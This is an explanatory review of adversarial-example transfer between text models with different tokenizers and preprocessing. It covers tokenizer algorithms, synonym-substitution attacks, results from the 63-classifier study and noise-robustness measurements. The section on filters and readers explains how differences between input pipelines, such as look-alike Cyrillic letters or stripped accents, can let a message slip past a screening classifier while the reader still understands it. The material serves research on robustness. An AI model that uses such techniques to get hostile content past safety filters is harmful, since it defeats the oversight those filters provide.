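# Transferability of Adversarial Examples Between Models with Different Tokenizers or Preprocessing

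## Adversarial examples, tokenizers and the steps before the model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still take it to mean the same thing. The usual illustration is a photo of a dog with faint noise added. A person still sees a dog, but a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) gives it another label. In text, the change might be a synonym, a doubled letter, or a character from another alphabet that looks just like the one it replaces.

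For images there is a tidy mathematical statement of what the attacker is after, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, give it as a search problem. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and f the classifier. Let L be a loss function, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that

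maximises L(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The condition on the right keeps x′ within a small distance ε of the original. The review's own tests limit the change in each pixel value to 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The simplest method computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest, and takes one step in that direction.

Text fits this scheme badly. Letters are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a tiny amount, and no agreed measure of distance guarantees that an altered sentence keeps its meaning. Attackers replace ε with rules of thumb, such as allowing only synonym swaps or only one or two changed letters, and whether the meaning survives is still partly a matter of judgement.

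Computing a gradient requires access to the model's parameters, which an attacker seldom has for the *target model*, the defender's system. A *query attack* avoids this requirement by repeatedly sending inputs to the target and using the outputs to guide its changes. Some query attacks need the target's confidence scores, but the Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs only the final label. It starts with an input altered so heavily that the target already misclassifies it, then gradually reduces the alteration while keeping the input misclassified.

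The alternative is a *transfer attack*. The attacker uses full access to a model they hold, the *surrogate model*, to make adversarial examples, then sends the finished examples to the target, hoping they also work there. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a typical setup, in which the attacker knows everything about the surrogate, knows nothing about the target's parameters, and sends the target no queries while making the examples. The defender therefore has no earlier failed attempts to notice. However, the examples may fail on the target because the attacker optimised them against a different model. Optimising harder against the surrogate does not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues note that when the basic method takes many small steps instead of one, its examples work very well against the surrogate but transfer poorly.

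*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the *transfer rate*, which it calls the "fooling rate", as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. If an attacker alters 1,000 texts, 800 of them fool the surrogate, and 240 of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is 240/800, or 30%.

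The attack success rate in Wang and colleagues is instead the share of all adversarial examples that fool the target, whether or not they fooled the surrogate. If 10 of the 200 examples that failed against the surrogate in the example above fooled the target anyway, this measure would give 250/1,000, or 25%. The target may also have got some of the original inputs wrong, and unless the experimenter excludes those, ordinary mistakes count as successful transfers.

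### What happens before the model

So far f has stood for the whole system, as though the model received the raw input. It does not. Software resizes a photograph, turns a sound recording into a table of frequencies, and cuts a sentence into pieces that it then replaces with numbers. A more honest way to write a system is

F(x) = f(p(x)),

where x is the raw input, p is the *input pipeline* (everything that happens on the way in) and f is the model proper. The attacker controls x. The model only ever receives p(x).

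For text, p has several stages, which Hugging Face's course page *Normalization and pre-tokenization* describes in order. Normalization cleans up the characters. For example, the tokenizer for one version of Google's text model BERT turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?", dropping capitals and accents. Pre-tokenization then splits the text into rough words, and the main algorithm splits those words into tokens, the units in the model's vocabulary. Even the early stages differ between systems. BERT's tokenizer treats two consecutive spaces as one, whereas the tokenizer for OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 keeps the extra space as a token.

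That difference is enough to rule out some attacks entirely. If p(x′) = p(x), then F(x′) = F(x) for any model f. Because of this property, called *invariance*, an attack that only adds extra spaces cannot work against a classifier with BERT's tokenizer, though it might work against one with GPT-2's. Invariance is often only approximate. For example, shrinking an image averages away some of the noise an attacker added but leaves the rest.

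A query attack adapts to the target's preprocessing more or less automatically, because every response it gets reflects the target's own pipeline. A transfer attack has no such feedback. Research on transfer often keeps the pipeline fixed, for good reasons. Wang and colleagues, for example, resize all their test images to 224 × 224 pixels, which makes the attacks comparable but also excludes differences in image size from the comparison.

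### How tokenizers split words

Three methods of splitting words dominate. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, the most popular is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 language models use. Unigram comes next, in models such as T5, while BERT and its relatives use WordPiece. All three keep common words whole and break rare ones into fragments, but they differ in where they split them.

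BPE began as a compression algorithm, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to splitting words. The algorithm starts by splitting every word in a training text into single characters. It then counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the designer chose in advance. The result is an ordered list of merges. In an example from Hugging Face, the corpus contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The pair u+g occurs 20 times, more than any other, so "ug" becomes the first new token. The next most frequent pair is u+n, with 16 occurrences, so "un" becomes the second.

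Splitting a new word means replaying that list. As Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, describe it, the tokenizer breaks the word into characters, applies whichever available merge has the highest priority, and repeats until no merge on the list fits. Take a tokenizer that has learned just four merges, in this order: l+o, lo+w, e+r, low+er. (The example simplifies one from Sennrich and colleagues and adds the last merge.) The word "lower" goes through these steps:

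- l, o, w, e, r
- lo, w, e, r
- low, e, r
- low, er
- lower

It ends as a single token. Now type "lowwer". The first three merges go through as before and produce low, w, er. The fourth needs "low" and "er" side by side, and the stray "w" sits between them. The word stays in three pieces. This change in how a word splits, after some of its characters change, is *re-segmentation*, and the amount of it depends a good deal on where the change falls:

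| Spelling | Tokens |
|---|---|
| lower | lower |
| lowr | low, r |
| lowwer | low, w, er |
| loewr | lo, e, w, r |
| lower, with a Cyrillic "о" | l, (unknown), w, er |

In the last row, the Cyrillic letter looks the same as the Latin one but is a different character, so the early merge l+o never happens, and the tokenizer can't go on to build "low" and then "lower". The toy vocabulary has no entry for the Cyrillic letter and replaces it with a marker for "unknown". GPT-2 and many later models avoid unknowns by running BPE on bytes, the 256 basic units in which computers store text, so that any character can be represented as a sequence of known tokens.

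WordPiece also learns its vocabulary by merging, but it discards the list of merges and keeps only the vocabulary. To split a word, it takes the longest token that matches the beginning, cuts there, and repeats this on the rest. An example in Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* shows that WordPiece and BPE can split the same correctly spelled word differently even when they have the same vocabulary. The word is "hugs", and the learned merges are g+s, h+u and hu+g, in that order. WordPiece takes "hug" first, which leaves "s". BPE applies the merges in order, so it joins "g" and "s" before it joins "h" and "u". The "g" is then no longer available to form "hug", and the result is "hu" and "gs".

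Another difference might matter more to an attacker. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) explains that when WordPiece cannot match the rest of a word, it maps the entire word to a single unknown token, not just the offending character. On the toy vocabulary above, "lower" with a Cyrillic "о" would leave a WordPiece model with no trace of the word, while BPE would at least preserve "er". Real vocabularies contain far more characters, so it takes a fairly unusual one to trigger the effect.

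Unigram works from the other end. It starts with a large set of candidate tokens, gives each a probability, and discards the ones it can best do without. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, who proposed the method, treats the tokens in a word as independent, so the probability of a split x₁, …, xₘ is just the product

P = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₘ),

and the tokenizer picks the split for which this is highest. Trying every split would be slow for long strings. A standard shortcut, the Viterbi algorithm, moves through the word from left to right and remembers only the best way of reaching each position. Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* applies it to "unhug", with probabilities from the small corpus of hugs and pugs. After two letters the best route is the single token "un", at 16/210 or about 0.076 (the route u, n comes to only 0.013). At the end of the word, un followed by hug scores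 about 0.0054. The alternative un, hu, g scores about 0.0005, and so the answer is un, hug. Splits with fewer tokens tend to win, because each extra token multiplies the total by another small fraction.

BPE applies one merge at a time and never undoes a merge, while Unigram compares whole splits of a word, so the two can split the same word quite differently. In *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining*, Bostrom and Durrett (2020) show that their BPE tokenizer splits "tricycles" into t, ric, y, cles, while their Unigram tokenizer splits it into tri, cycle, s. For "nanotechnology", BPE gives n, an, ote, chn, ology and Unigram gives nano, technology.

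The way text is split into tokens matters because the model receives a number for each token instead of its letters. The model looks up a list of values under that number, and the spelling plays no further part. Kudo gives five ways to split "Hello World" with a single vocabulary. One becomes the numbers 13586, 137, 255 and another becomes 320, 7363, 255, and a translation model handles them as completely different inputs. In the toy example, "lower" and "lowwer" have no tokens in common. A model trained on "low" and "er" in many settings may well still put them together correctly, but it has to have learned to do this, and the attacker looks for cases where it has not.

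### Three kinds of mismatch

A *pipeline mismatch* is a difference between the input pipelines of two systems, or between what a person perceives and what a model receives. It can help or hinder an attacker, depending on whose pipelines differ.

A surrogate and a target can be written as Fₛ(x) = fₛ(pₛ(x)) and Fₜ(x) = fₜ(pₜ(x)). The attacker has adjusted x′ until fₛ gets pₛ(x′) wrong, but the target receives pₜ(x′), which the attacker has not optimised. In the extreme case, as with the extra spaces, pₜ(x′) equals pₜ(x) and the attack fails. More often the change reaches the target in another form. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer trained on web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one trained on carefully edited text. An attacker whose surrogate has the second tokenizer might find that "teh" splits a word in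 a way that helps the attack. If the target has the first tokenizer, "teh" is one familiar token, and the attack may fail.

A mismatch in tokenizer or preprocessing between surrogate and target can block an attack. It is hard to tell how much of the blocking is due to this mismatch, since two published models usually differ in training data and design as well as in tokenizer. To allow a clean comparison, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that are identical except for the tokenizer. For text classifiers, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* that the tokenization scheme affected transfer more than the other factors they varied, which strongly suggests that the tokenizer matters.

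Differences in tokenizers or preprocessing do not always stop an attack from transferring. Replacing a word with a misleading synonym changes the input under any reasonable tokenizer, and the change may fool two models for the same reason, such as a bias in the data both learned from. Attackers can also prepare for preprocessing they do not know. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reports that building suitable image transformations into an attack made it transfer better to face-recognition systems with other preprocessing, but made it slightly less effective when the preprocessing matched.

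The attacker's goal is different when the two systems are a *filter* and a *reader*. The filter is a classifier that screens text, such as a spam detector, and the reader is the person or model that acts on whatever gets through. The attacker needs an adversarial example that fools the filter but does not transfer to the reader, because a message that confused both would get past the filter and then fail when the reader could not understand it.

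This can be put exactly. Let x be a message that the filter blocks, let C(x′) be the filter's verdict on an altered version x′, and let R(x′) be what the reader takes x′ to mean. The *exploitable region* is the set of inputs that the filter judges harmless and that the reader still understands as originally meant:

E(x) = { x′ : C(x′) = harmless and R(x′) = R(x) }.

Inputs can fall into this set just because the filter is a weaker model than the reader, but a difference in pipelines can make them much easier to find. Suppose the reader's pipeline strips accents and the filter's pipeline leaves them in. An attacker who adds accents to a forbidden message knows that the reader will receive the original, letter for letter. That satisfies half of the definition, so the attacker only has to find a pattern of accents that the filter misjudges.

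If instead the filter strips accents and the reader does not, adding accents does not help the attacker, because the filter receives the original message and blocks it as before. The attack's success therefore depends on which pipeline discards the change, not just on whether the two differ. Differences between tokenizers are rarely this clear-cut, because a re-segmented word usually reaches both systems altered. The attacker can still exploit them if the filter's WordPiece tokenizer replaces the whole word with an unknown token while the reader's byte-level BPE tokenizer preserves enough fragments for the reader to infer the word.

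The remaining mismatch is between what a person sees and what a model receives. When a Cyrillic "о" replaces the Latin "o" in "lower", a person still sees "lower" and has no reason to suspect anything, but the model receives several fragments or an unknown token. Altıntaş and colleagues include look-alike letters of this sort in their benchmark, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Resizing can create a similar mismatch with images, where a person sees one thing in the full-size picture and the model receives another after software shrinks it.

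Every adversarial example depends, in a loose sense, on a gap between people and models, but the gap can arise at different steps. With faint noise on a photograph, p outputs a picture that a person would still recognise, and the error happens in f. With the Cyrillic letter or the shrunken image, p(x′) has already lost or replaced what the person saw, so even a model that handled p(x′) flawlessly could give an answer that looks absurd to anyone who had seen only x′.

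## Word substitutions tested across 63 text classifiers

The finding that tokenization affects transfer more than other differences between text classifiers comes from a single experiment, in a 2020 preprint by Yuan and colleagues. They made adversarial examples against 63 models and tried them on the other models in the pool, the first systematic test of its kind. The newest models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, date from 2019, and most of the rest are small networks of a type that large pretrained models have since largely displaced. But no later study seems to have repeated the comparison at this scale, and it is easy to read too much into the result.

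Sixty of the 63 models come from pairing each of ten networks with each of six kinds of input. The networks are LSTMs, which process a text in order and keep a running memory of it; bidirectional LSTMs, which do the same from both ends; and convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect short patterns anywhere in the text. They have one to six layers. Four of the six kinds of input split the text into whole words and differ only in the starting values of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. These values are either random or come from one of three published collections (GloVe, word2vec and fastText) learned from large bodies of text. The fifth kind of input is single characters, and the sixth combines words and characters, using embeddings from a pretrained model called ELMo.

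The other three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, are transformers that take subwords as input and had extensive pretraining on general text. Every model in the pool learned both to sort AG News items into four topics and to classify sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative.

Both of the attacks in the study replace words with synonyms. They need the classifier's confidence scores, which is no obstacle here because the attacker owns the surrogate. The first attack, PWWS, is greedy. Its inventors, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, give each word i in a text the score

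Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ.

Sᵢ, the word's saliency, is the drop in the probability of the correct label when a marker for "unknown" replaces the word. ΔPᵢ is the drop when the most damaging synonym replaces it. Softmax turns the saliencies of all the words into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS replaces words in order of their scores, highest first, and stops as soon as the label changes. Sometimes one replacement is enough, as when changing "nuclear" to "atomic" in a news item about South Korea's uranium experiments switched a character-level classifier's label from Sci/Tech to World.

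Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) introduced the second attack, a genetic algorithm (GA), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. It makes a set of copies of the text, replaces one randomly chosen word in each, and scores the copies by the probability the classifier assigns to a wrong label. High-scoring copies become parents. A child takes each word from one parent or the other at random, undergoes one more replacement, and joins the next generation. The search ends when a copy fools the classifier. In one example, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", among other changes, led the classifier to label a scathing review positive.

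Yuan and colleagues gave both attacks the same synonyms, from the lexical database WordNet, and required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original. They also removed GA's step of using a language model to reject words that do not fit the context, because that step would have eliminated about 65% of the candidates. These choices make the two attacks easier to compare but produce some odd sentences.

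For each dataset, they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts, then randomly picked 500 adversarial examples that had fooled the surrogate and tested them on the other models. The transfer rates include some texts that the target models would have misclassified without the attack. The word-level CNN that Ren and colleagues trained on AG News misclassified about 9% of the original texts, so such errors may account for a few percentage points of any low transfer rate.

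### Subtracting the base rate

Some models are easier to fool than others, whatever the source of the examples, so raw transfer rates reflect both this and the effect of the differences under study. Yuan and colleagues give an example with three hypothetical models. Examples made on model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time. Examples made on a second copy of A fool A 90% of the time, and examples made on a second copy of B fool B 60% of the time. The raw transfer rate from C is higher for A, but using C instead of a copy of the target lowers the success rate by 20 points against A and only 10 against B.

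The rate between two copies is the *base rate*. To measure it, the researchers trained each target design twice, with identical settings but different random starting values, attacked one copy and tested the examples on the other. Writing B(t) for the base rate of target t and T(s→t) for the transfer rate from surrogate s, the quantity of interest is

gap = B(t) − T(s→t).

A large gap means that the difference between s and t protects the target. The correction is a sensible one, because even a perfect guess at the target's design would leave the attacker with different random starting values. The researchers then varied one factor at a time and averaged the gaps:

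| What differs between surrogate and target | AG News, PWWS | AG News, GA | Movie reviews, PWWS | Movie reviews, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 0.286 | 0.030 | 0.285 | 0.049 |
| Architecture | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.021 |
| Embedding | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.114 | 0.015 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

Under PWWS, a difference in tokenization lowers the attacker's success rate by almost 29 percentage points on both datasets. Only architecture on AG News has a comparable effect. Yuan and colleagues conclude that tokenization matters most "no matter what attack algorithm or dataset is used". They are right about the ranking, since the four factors come in the same order in every column, but the conclusion is misleading about the size of the effect. Under GA, the tokenization gap on AG News is 3 points, about a tenth of the gap under PWWS.

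A difference of three points on 500 texts is 15 texts, compared with 9 for architecture. For a single pair of models with a transfer rate near one half, chance alone would typically move the result by about two points. Averaging over many pairs reduces that noise, though perhaps by less than the number of pairs suggests, because they share models and texts. The movie reviews show the same order with a wider margin, so the ranking is probably real, but the effects are small.

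A small gap can also arise in two very different ways. If GA examples fool a copy of the target 90% of the time and a model with another tokenization 87% of the time, the gap is 0.030 and tokenization hardly matters. If the rates are 10% and 7%, the gap is still 0.030, but the examples rarely transfer even to the copy, and changing the tokenization removes almost a third of their successes. A ratio of the two rates would distinguish these cases.

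The design of GA makes low transfer to a copy plausible. PWWS targets the words that most affect the surrogate's prediction, and other models often depend on the same words. For one headline about the computer maker HP, most models in the pool depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP". GA chooses words at random and keeps combinations that fool the surrogate, but these may fool few other models. When the attacks could query their victims directly and change at most 30% of the words, GA fooled the 63 models on 82.4% of AG News texts on average, compared with 69.1% for PWWS. The safest conclusion is that tokenization was the largest of four factors for two synonym attacks, and a large factor in absolute terms for one of them.

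### Transfer between words, characters and BERT

The uncorrected transfer rates show where the large PWWS gap comes from. These are the AG News averages for five of the seven kinds of input that Yuan and colleagues report, with surrogates in the rows and targets in the columns:

| Surrogate | Words, random start | Words, GloVe | Characters | ELMo | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, random start | 0.457 | 0.389 | 0.214 | 0.315 | 0.166 |
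| Words, GloVe | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.219 | 0.336 | 0.174 |
| Characters | 0.261 | 0.233 | 0.386 | 0.300 | 0.186 |
| ELMo | 0.406 | 0.379 | 0.256 | 0.679 | 0.216 |
| BERT family | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.328 | 0.408 | 0.396 |

The study's best evidence that the input pipeline itself affects transfer comes from comparing the randomly initialized word models with the character models. Neither group is pretrained, and both use the same ten networks. Against a character-level target, examples from other character models succeed at a rate of 0.386 and examples from word models at 0.214. Against a word-level target, the rates are 0.457 for examples from word models and 0.261 for examples from character models. In both cases, using a surrogate that splits text differently from the target reduces the success rate by a bit under half.

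Vocabulary is probably one reason. For the HP headline, the researchers measured how much each of eight substitutes for "Storage" lowered the score of the correct label. In each of the twelve word models they plotted, five substitutes ("entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition", "warehousing" and "repositing") had exactly the same effect. Probably none of the five was in the vocabulary, so the models received the same "unknown" token for each. A synonym attack on a word model can therefore amount to erasing a word. A character model still receives the letters of "storehouse", including "store", so there is no reason to expect an attack that depended on the erasure to work on it. Missing vocabulary cannot explain everything, since the most damaging substitute in most of the word models was "depot", which was in their vocabulary.

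Adversarial examples from word models with random starts transfer to the BERT family at a rate of 0.166, the lowest in the table, while those from the BERT family transfer to the word models at 0.348. Part of this asymmetry reflects how hard each target is to fool in general. The rates within each group can serve as rough base rates, though they average over different designs. Relative to them, the attacker loses 0.230 going from words to BERT and 0.109 going from BERT to words, so the asymmetry shrinks but does not disappear.

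Vocabulary could explain the remaining asymmetry, but the results for character models count against this. A rare synonym that fools BERT becomes an unknown token in a word model and may still cause an error there, while a synonym that fooled a word model only because it was outside the model's vocabulary may not affect BERT. Character models can also process rare words, so they should show the same asymmetry with word models, but they do not. With the same rough correction, the loss is 0.172 from word to character models and 0.196 from character to word models.

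Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that the BERT family's predictions depend on more of the words, so changing a few of them has less effect. Another possible explanation, which also has little to do with tokenizers, is a selection effect. When PWWS attacked BERT directly, with the 30% limit on changed words, it succeeded on only 33.2% of AG News texts, compared with 64.1% for an LSTM and 76.1% for a CNN. Only the texts on which an attack succeeds go on to the transfer test, and those that succeed against BERT are likely to be fragile ones on which many classifiers would fail.

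### Tokenization mixed with pretraining

Every subword model in the pool is also a pretrained transformer, and the pool has no BERT with a whole-word vocabulary. A word-level LSTM and BERT therefore differ in tokenizer, pretraining and architecture, and the contribution of each to the rate of 0.166 cannot be separated. Yuan and colleagues name both pretraining and subwords as probable reasons for BERT's resistance.

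With the network held fixed, the experimenters could vary tokenization only among word, character and word-plus-character inputs, and the last of these comes with ELMo's pretraining. The figure of 0.286 therefore mostly reflects the difference between words and characters. It has very little bearing on the choice developers usually face today, between one subword tokenizer and another. The pool included all three common subword methods (WordPiece in BERT, byte-level BPE in RoBERTa and Unigram in ALBERT), but the "BERT family" entries average over them.

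Pretraining or architecture probably accounts for much of the low transfer rate into BERT, although the study cannot establish this. The character models suggest that the tokenizer could matter a lot, because they have no pretraining and word-level examples still transfer to them at only 0.214, not far above the 0.166 for BERT. But subwords are much closer to words than characters are. BERT's tokenizer keeps common words whole, so when an attacker replaces one common word with another, such as "nuclear" with "atomic", BERT and a word model receive the change in practically the same form. A difference in tokenization can hardly explain why such a swap fails against BERT.

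More pretraining did not consistently make models harder to fool. Pretrained embeddings alone made little difference, except for GloVe. Examples from randomly initialized word models transferred to other such models at 0.457, to word2vec models at 0.445, to fastText models at 0.434 and to GloVe models at 0.389. In the full matrix in the paper's appendix, examples made on a two-layer LSTM with word2vec embeddings fooled BERT 12% of the time, RoBERTa 17% and ALBERT 19%. RoBERTa did worse than BERT here even though it was pretrained on far more text. Within the BERT family, however, Yuan and colleagues found that models with more pretraining data were harder to fool with examples from models with less. The three models also use different tokenizers, so neither result isolates the effect of pretraining.

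The choice of attacks also limits the conclusion. PWWS and GA both insert correctly spelled words, so the results don't reflect differences in how tokenizers split misspelled words, which is the most obvious way for them to disagree. A test with character edits might have ranked the four factors differently.

### Later tests

The contrast between words and characters has some independent support. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) made adversarial examples from Yelp reviews by substituting synonyms, then tested how well they transferred between four classifiers. Examples made on a word-level LSTM cut the accuracy of a word-level CNN from 94.2% to 85.2%, but that of a character-level CNN only from 94.9% to 91.0%. Examples made on the word-level CNN cut the LSTM's accuracy from 94.7% to 82.5% and the character-level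 network's to 90.0%. In both cases, the character-level network's accuracy fell less than half as much as the other word-level model's. However, the character-level network was also much deeper than the others, which may explain part of the difference. None of the four classifiers was a pretrained transformer, so the test doesn't show whether the contrast holds for BERT.

The asymmetry between BERT and older networks is less dependable. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) gives accuracies in both directions for BERT and a bidirectional LSTM. With the better of its two search methods, the LSTM was less accurate on examples made against BERT than BERT was on examples made against the LSTM in two datasets. The LSTM scored 59.1% and BERT 64.3% on short movie reviews, and they scored 49.7% and 58.9% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows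 from another. On the longer IMDB movie reviews the order was reversed, with BERT at 77.5% and the LSTM at 79.4%. These accuracies are not corrected for a base rate.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a partial test on larger models in *TF-Attack*. They used BERT-Attack, which generates replacement words with BERT. Yuan's team had left this method out because its replacements are not always synonyms. On IMDB, examples made against a CNN fooled an LSTM 17.3% of the time, BERT 12.6%, and the language models LLaMA and Baichuan 12.1% and 21.8%. If word-level examples transferred best to word-level targets, the LSTM would have been fooled most often, but Baichuan was.

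The same table also shows an asymmetry between LLaMA and BERT. LLaMA's examples fooled BERT 16.6% of the time, while BERT's fooled LLaMA 8.7% of the time. The earlier explanation does not fit here, because both models are pretrained and both use subwords. Li and colleagues attribute the generally poor transfer to differences in which words most affect each model's predictions. In the sentence they plot, BERT's prediction depends mostly on a few words, while LLaMA's depends almost evenly on all of them. This explanation concerns the models themselves and would hold even if their tokenizers were identical.

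None of this is a replication on modern classifiers. The 2023 survey by Gu and colleagues presents the 63-model study as the comprehensive investigation for text classification, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, still call transfer attacks on text "under-explored". They also used AG News, but with newer target models. Adversarial examples made by substituting synonyms, using a group of small classifiers as surrogates, fooled Llama 3 on 38.7% of the texts, Mistral on 41.6% and GPT-3.5 on 32.3%. This at least shows that such attacks still work on the language models that replaced LSTMs. The figures are not comparable with the transfer rates above, because an attack counted as successful if any of up to ten candidates worked. The surrogates were also a mixed group, so the effect of the tokenizer cannot be isolated.

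The fourteen language models from Altıntaş and colleagues are matched except for their tokenizers, a control that the 63-model study lacked. On questions with natural variations such as misspellings, missing accents and unusual formatting, the models lost between 17% and 27% of their accuracy on average, depending on the tokenizer. With one tokenizer held fixed, increasing the model from 300 million to 7 billion parameters reduced the loss only from 26% to 22%. The choice of tokenizer alone therefore affects robustness. But these results do not measure transfer, because every model faced the same altered questions and nobody had optimised them against a surrogate. One could measure transfer by turning the fourteen models into news classifiers, attacking each with PWWS and testing the resulting examples on the others, but nobody appears to have published that experiment.

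## Why typos affect models differently and missing words do not

The attacks on the 63 classifiers involved no misspellings. The best measurements of their effects come from a study of random noise. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) corrupted text in several ways and recorded how fast different models got worse. Removing words made the models decline at nearly the same rate, while changing characters made them decline at different rates.

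The study covers nine sentence-embedding models and 18 language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Sentence-embedding models turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, which search systems use to match queries with documents. In the main comparison, the researchers either replaced each character with a random one or deleted each word, in both cases with probability ε, which they raised in steps from 0 to 0.5.

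An embedding model's score measures how well its similarity ratings for pairs of sentences agree with human ratings. A language model's score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its next-token probabilities on clean and noisy text. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

To put the models on a common scale, Tao and colleagues divided each model's score at noise level ε by its own score on clean text. Call the result cₘ(ε) for model m. The *coefficient of variation* (CV) across models is then

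CV = average over all ε > 0 of [standard deviation of cₘ(ε) ÷ mean of cₘ(ε)],

where the standard deviation and the mean run over the models. If three models keep 50%, 60% and 70% of their scores at some noise level, the value there is about 14%. If they keep 87%, 88% and 89%, it is about 1%.

For the embedding models, the CV was 2.2% under word deletion and 14.2% under character replacement. Their scores fell roughly as e^(−kε), and across all nine models the decay rate k lay between 1.41 and 1.57 under word deletion and between 5.68 and 8.70 under character replacement. The contrast was similar on a search task, with CVs of 2.2% and 17.1%.

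Even if character noise does more damage than word deletion at the same ε, that can't explain why models differ more under character noise. The published ranges allow a rough check at similar levels of damage. Replacing 10% of the characters left the nine models with 51–63% of their scores, a range of 12 points. When 30% of the words were deleted instead, the models kept 63–65%, a range of only 2 points.

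For the language models, the CV was 2.0% with missing words and 4.8% with changed characters, which is a weaker contrast. When Tao and colleagues scaled each model's divergence by the level at which it stops rising, the CVs were 5.7% and 7.0%. Decay rates fitted to the same curves varied by 5.3% and 15.2%. Variation was higher with changed characters on all three measures, but it is hard to say by how much because the difference depends on the measure.

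The embedding models also faced other kinds of noise:

| Noise | CV across nine embedding models |
|---|---|
| Words swapped | 1.0% |
| Words deleted | 2.2% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 3.3% |
| Scanning errors, such as "rn" for "m" | 10.2% |
| Neighbouring keys on a keyboard | 11.4% |
| Characters replaced at random | 14.2% |
| Characters deleted | 19.1% |

Synonym replacement, the kind of edit that PWWS and GA make, falls clearly on the word side.

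### How one character disturbs several tokens

The toy tokenizer from the first section kept "lower" as a single token but split "lowwer" into low, w, er. Tao and colleagues measure this change with the *token-edit distance*, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. The typo produces a distance of three (one replacement and two insertions), while deleting the word produces a distance of one. Across five real tokenizers, the average distance was 2.7 to 3.7 for changing a single character and 1.0 to 1.7 for deleting a word.

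One changed character disturbs the sequence perhaps two or three times as much as one missing word. The study's main figure is 4 to 10 times because it compares equal rates of noise, and a text has more characters than words. At ε = 0.1, a five-letter word has a 10% chance of disappearing but a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one wrong character. The study's ratio is 6 to 10 at this rate and drops towards 4 as the noise increases. The per-edit figure is more relevant to an attacker who makes only one or two edits.

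Small changes easily re-segment words in languages other than English too. *SuTRA* (2026) describes a test that made small changes to the spelling or endings of 10,000 words each in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. It compares a BPE tokenizer's splits before and after the change by dividing the number of tokens they share by the number that appear in either. The averages were 0.39, 0.31 and 0.32. If two splits are the same length, a value of one third means they share half their tokens, so a small change typically replaced about half of them.

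A typo can affect models differently because the fragments it produces depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary. If two tokenizers both store "lower" as a single token, deleting the word removes the same token from both models' inputs. But misspelling it as "lowwer" might give one model "low", "w", "er" and the other "lo", "wwer".

The tokenizer explains only part of this difference. Training also helps explain why models agree about missing words. Tao and colleagues tested eight encoders as released, including BERT and RoBERTa, and found a CV of 14.3% under word deletion and 29.7% under character replacement. They then gave all eight the same contrastive training, which pulls the representations of related sentences together and pushes unrelated ones apart. The CV fell to 2.8% for word deletion and 13.0% for character replacement.

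The shared training made the encoders respond almost identically to missing words but not to typos, presumably because each tokenizer had already altered the input in its own way. Classifiers without such training may well respond differently from one another to missing words too. Training on noisy text, which is sometimes used to fix filters, made language models more robust but raised their CV under character noise from 4.9% to about 12%.

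### Does the tokenizer explain the spread?

If tokenizers cause the differences between models, models with the same tokenizer should differ less, and among the embedding models they did. The CV under character noise was 14.2% across all nine models, 5.6% in the group that Tao and colleagues describe as sharing the MiniLM tokenizer, and 8.6% in the group with BERT's WordPiece tokenizer. But the models within each group also have closely related networks, so the smaller spread could come from either the tokenizers or the networks. Elsewhere the study lists MiniLM and the BERT-based BGE models under a single WordPiece tokenizer, which suggests that the two groups differ in their networks and hardly at all in their tokenizers.

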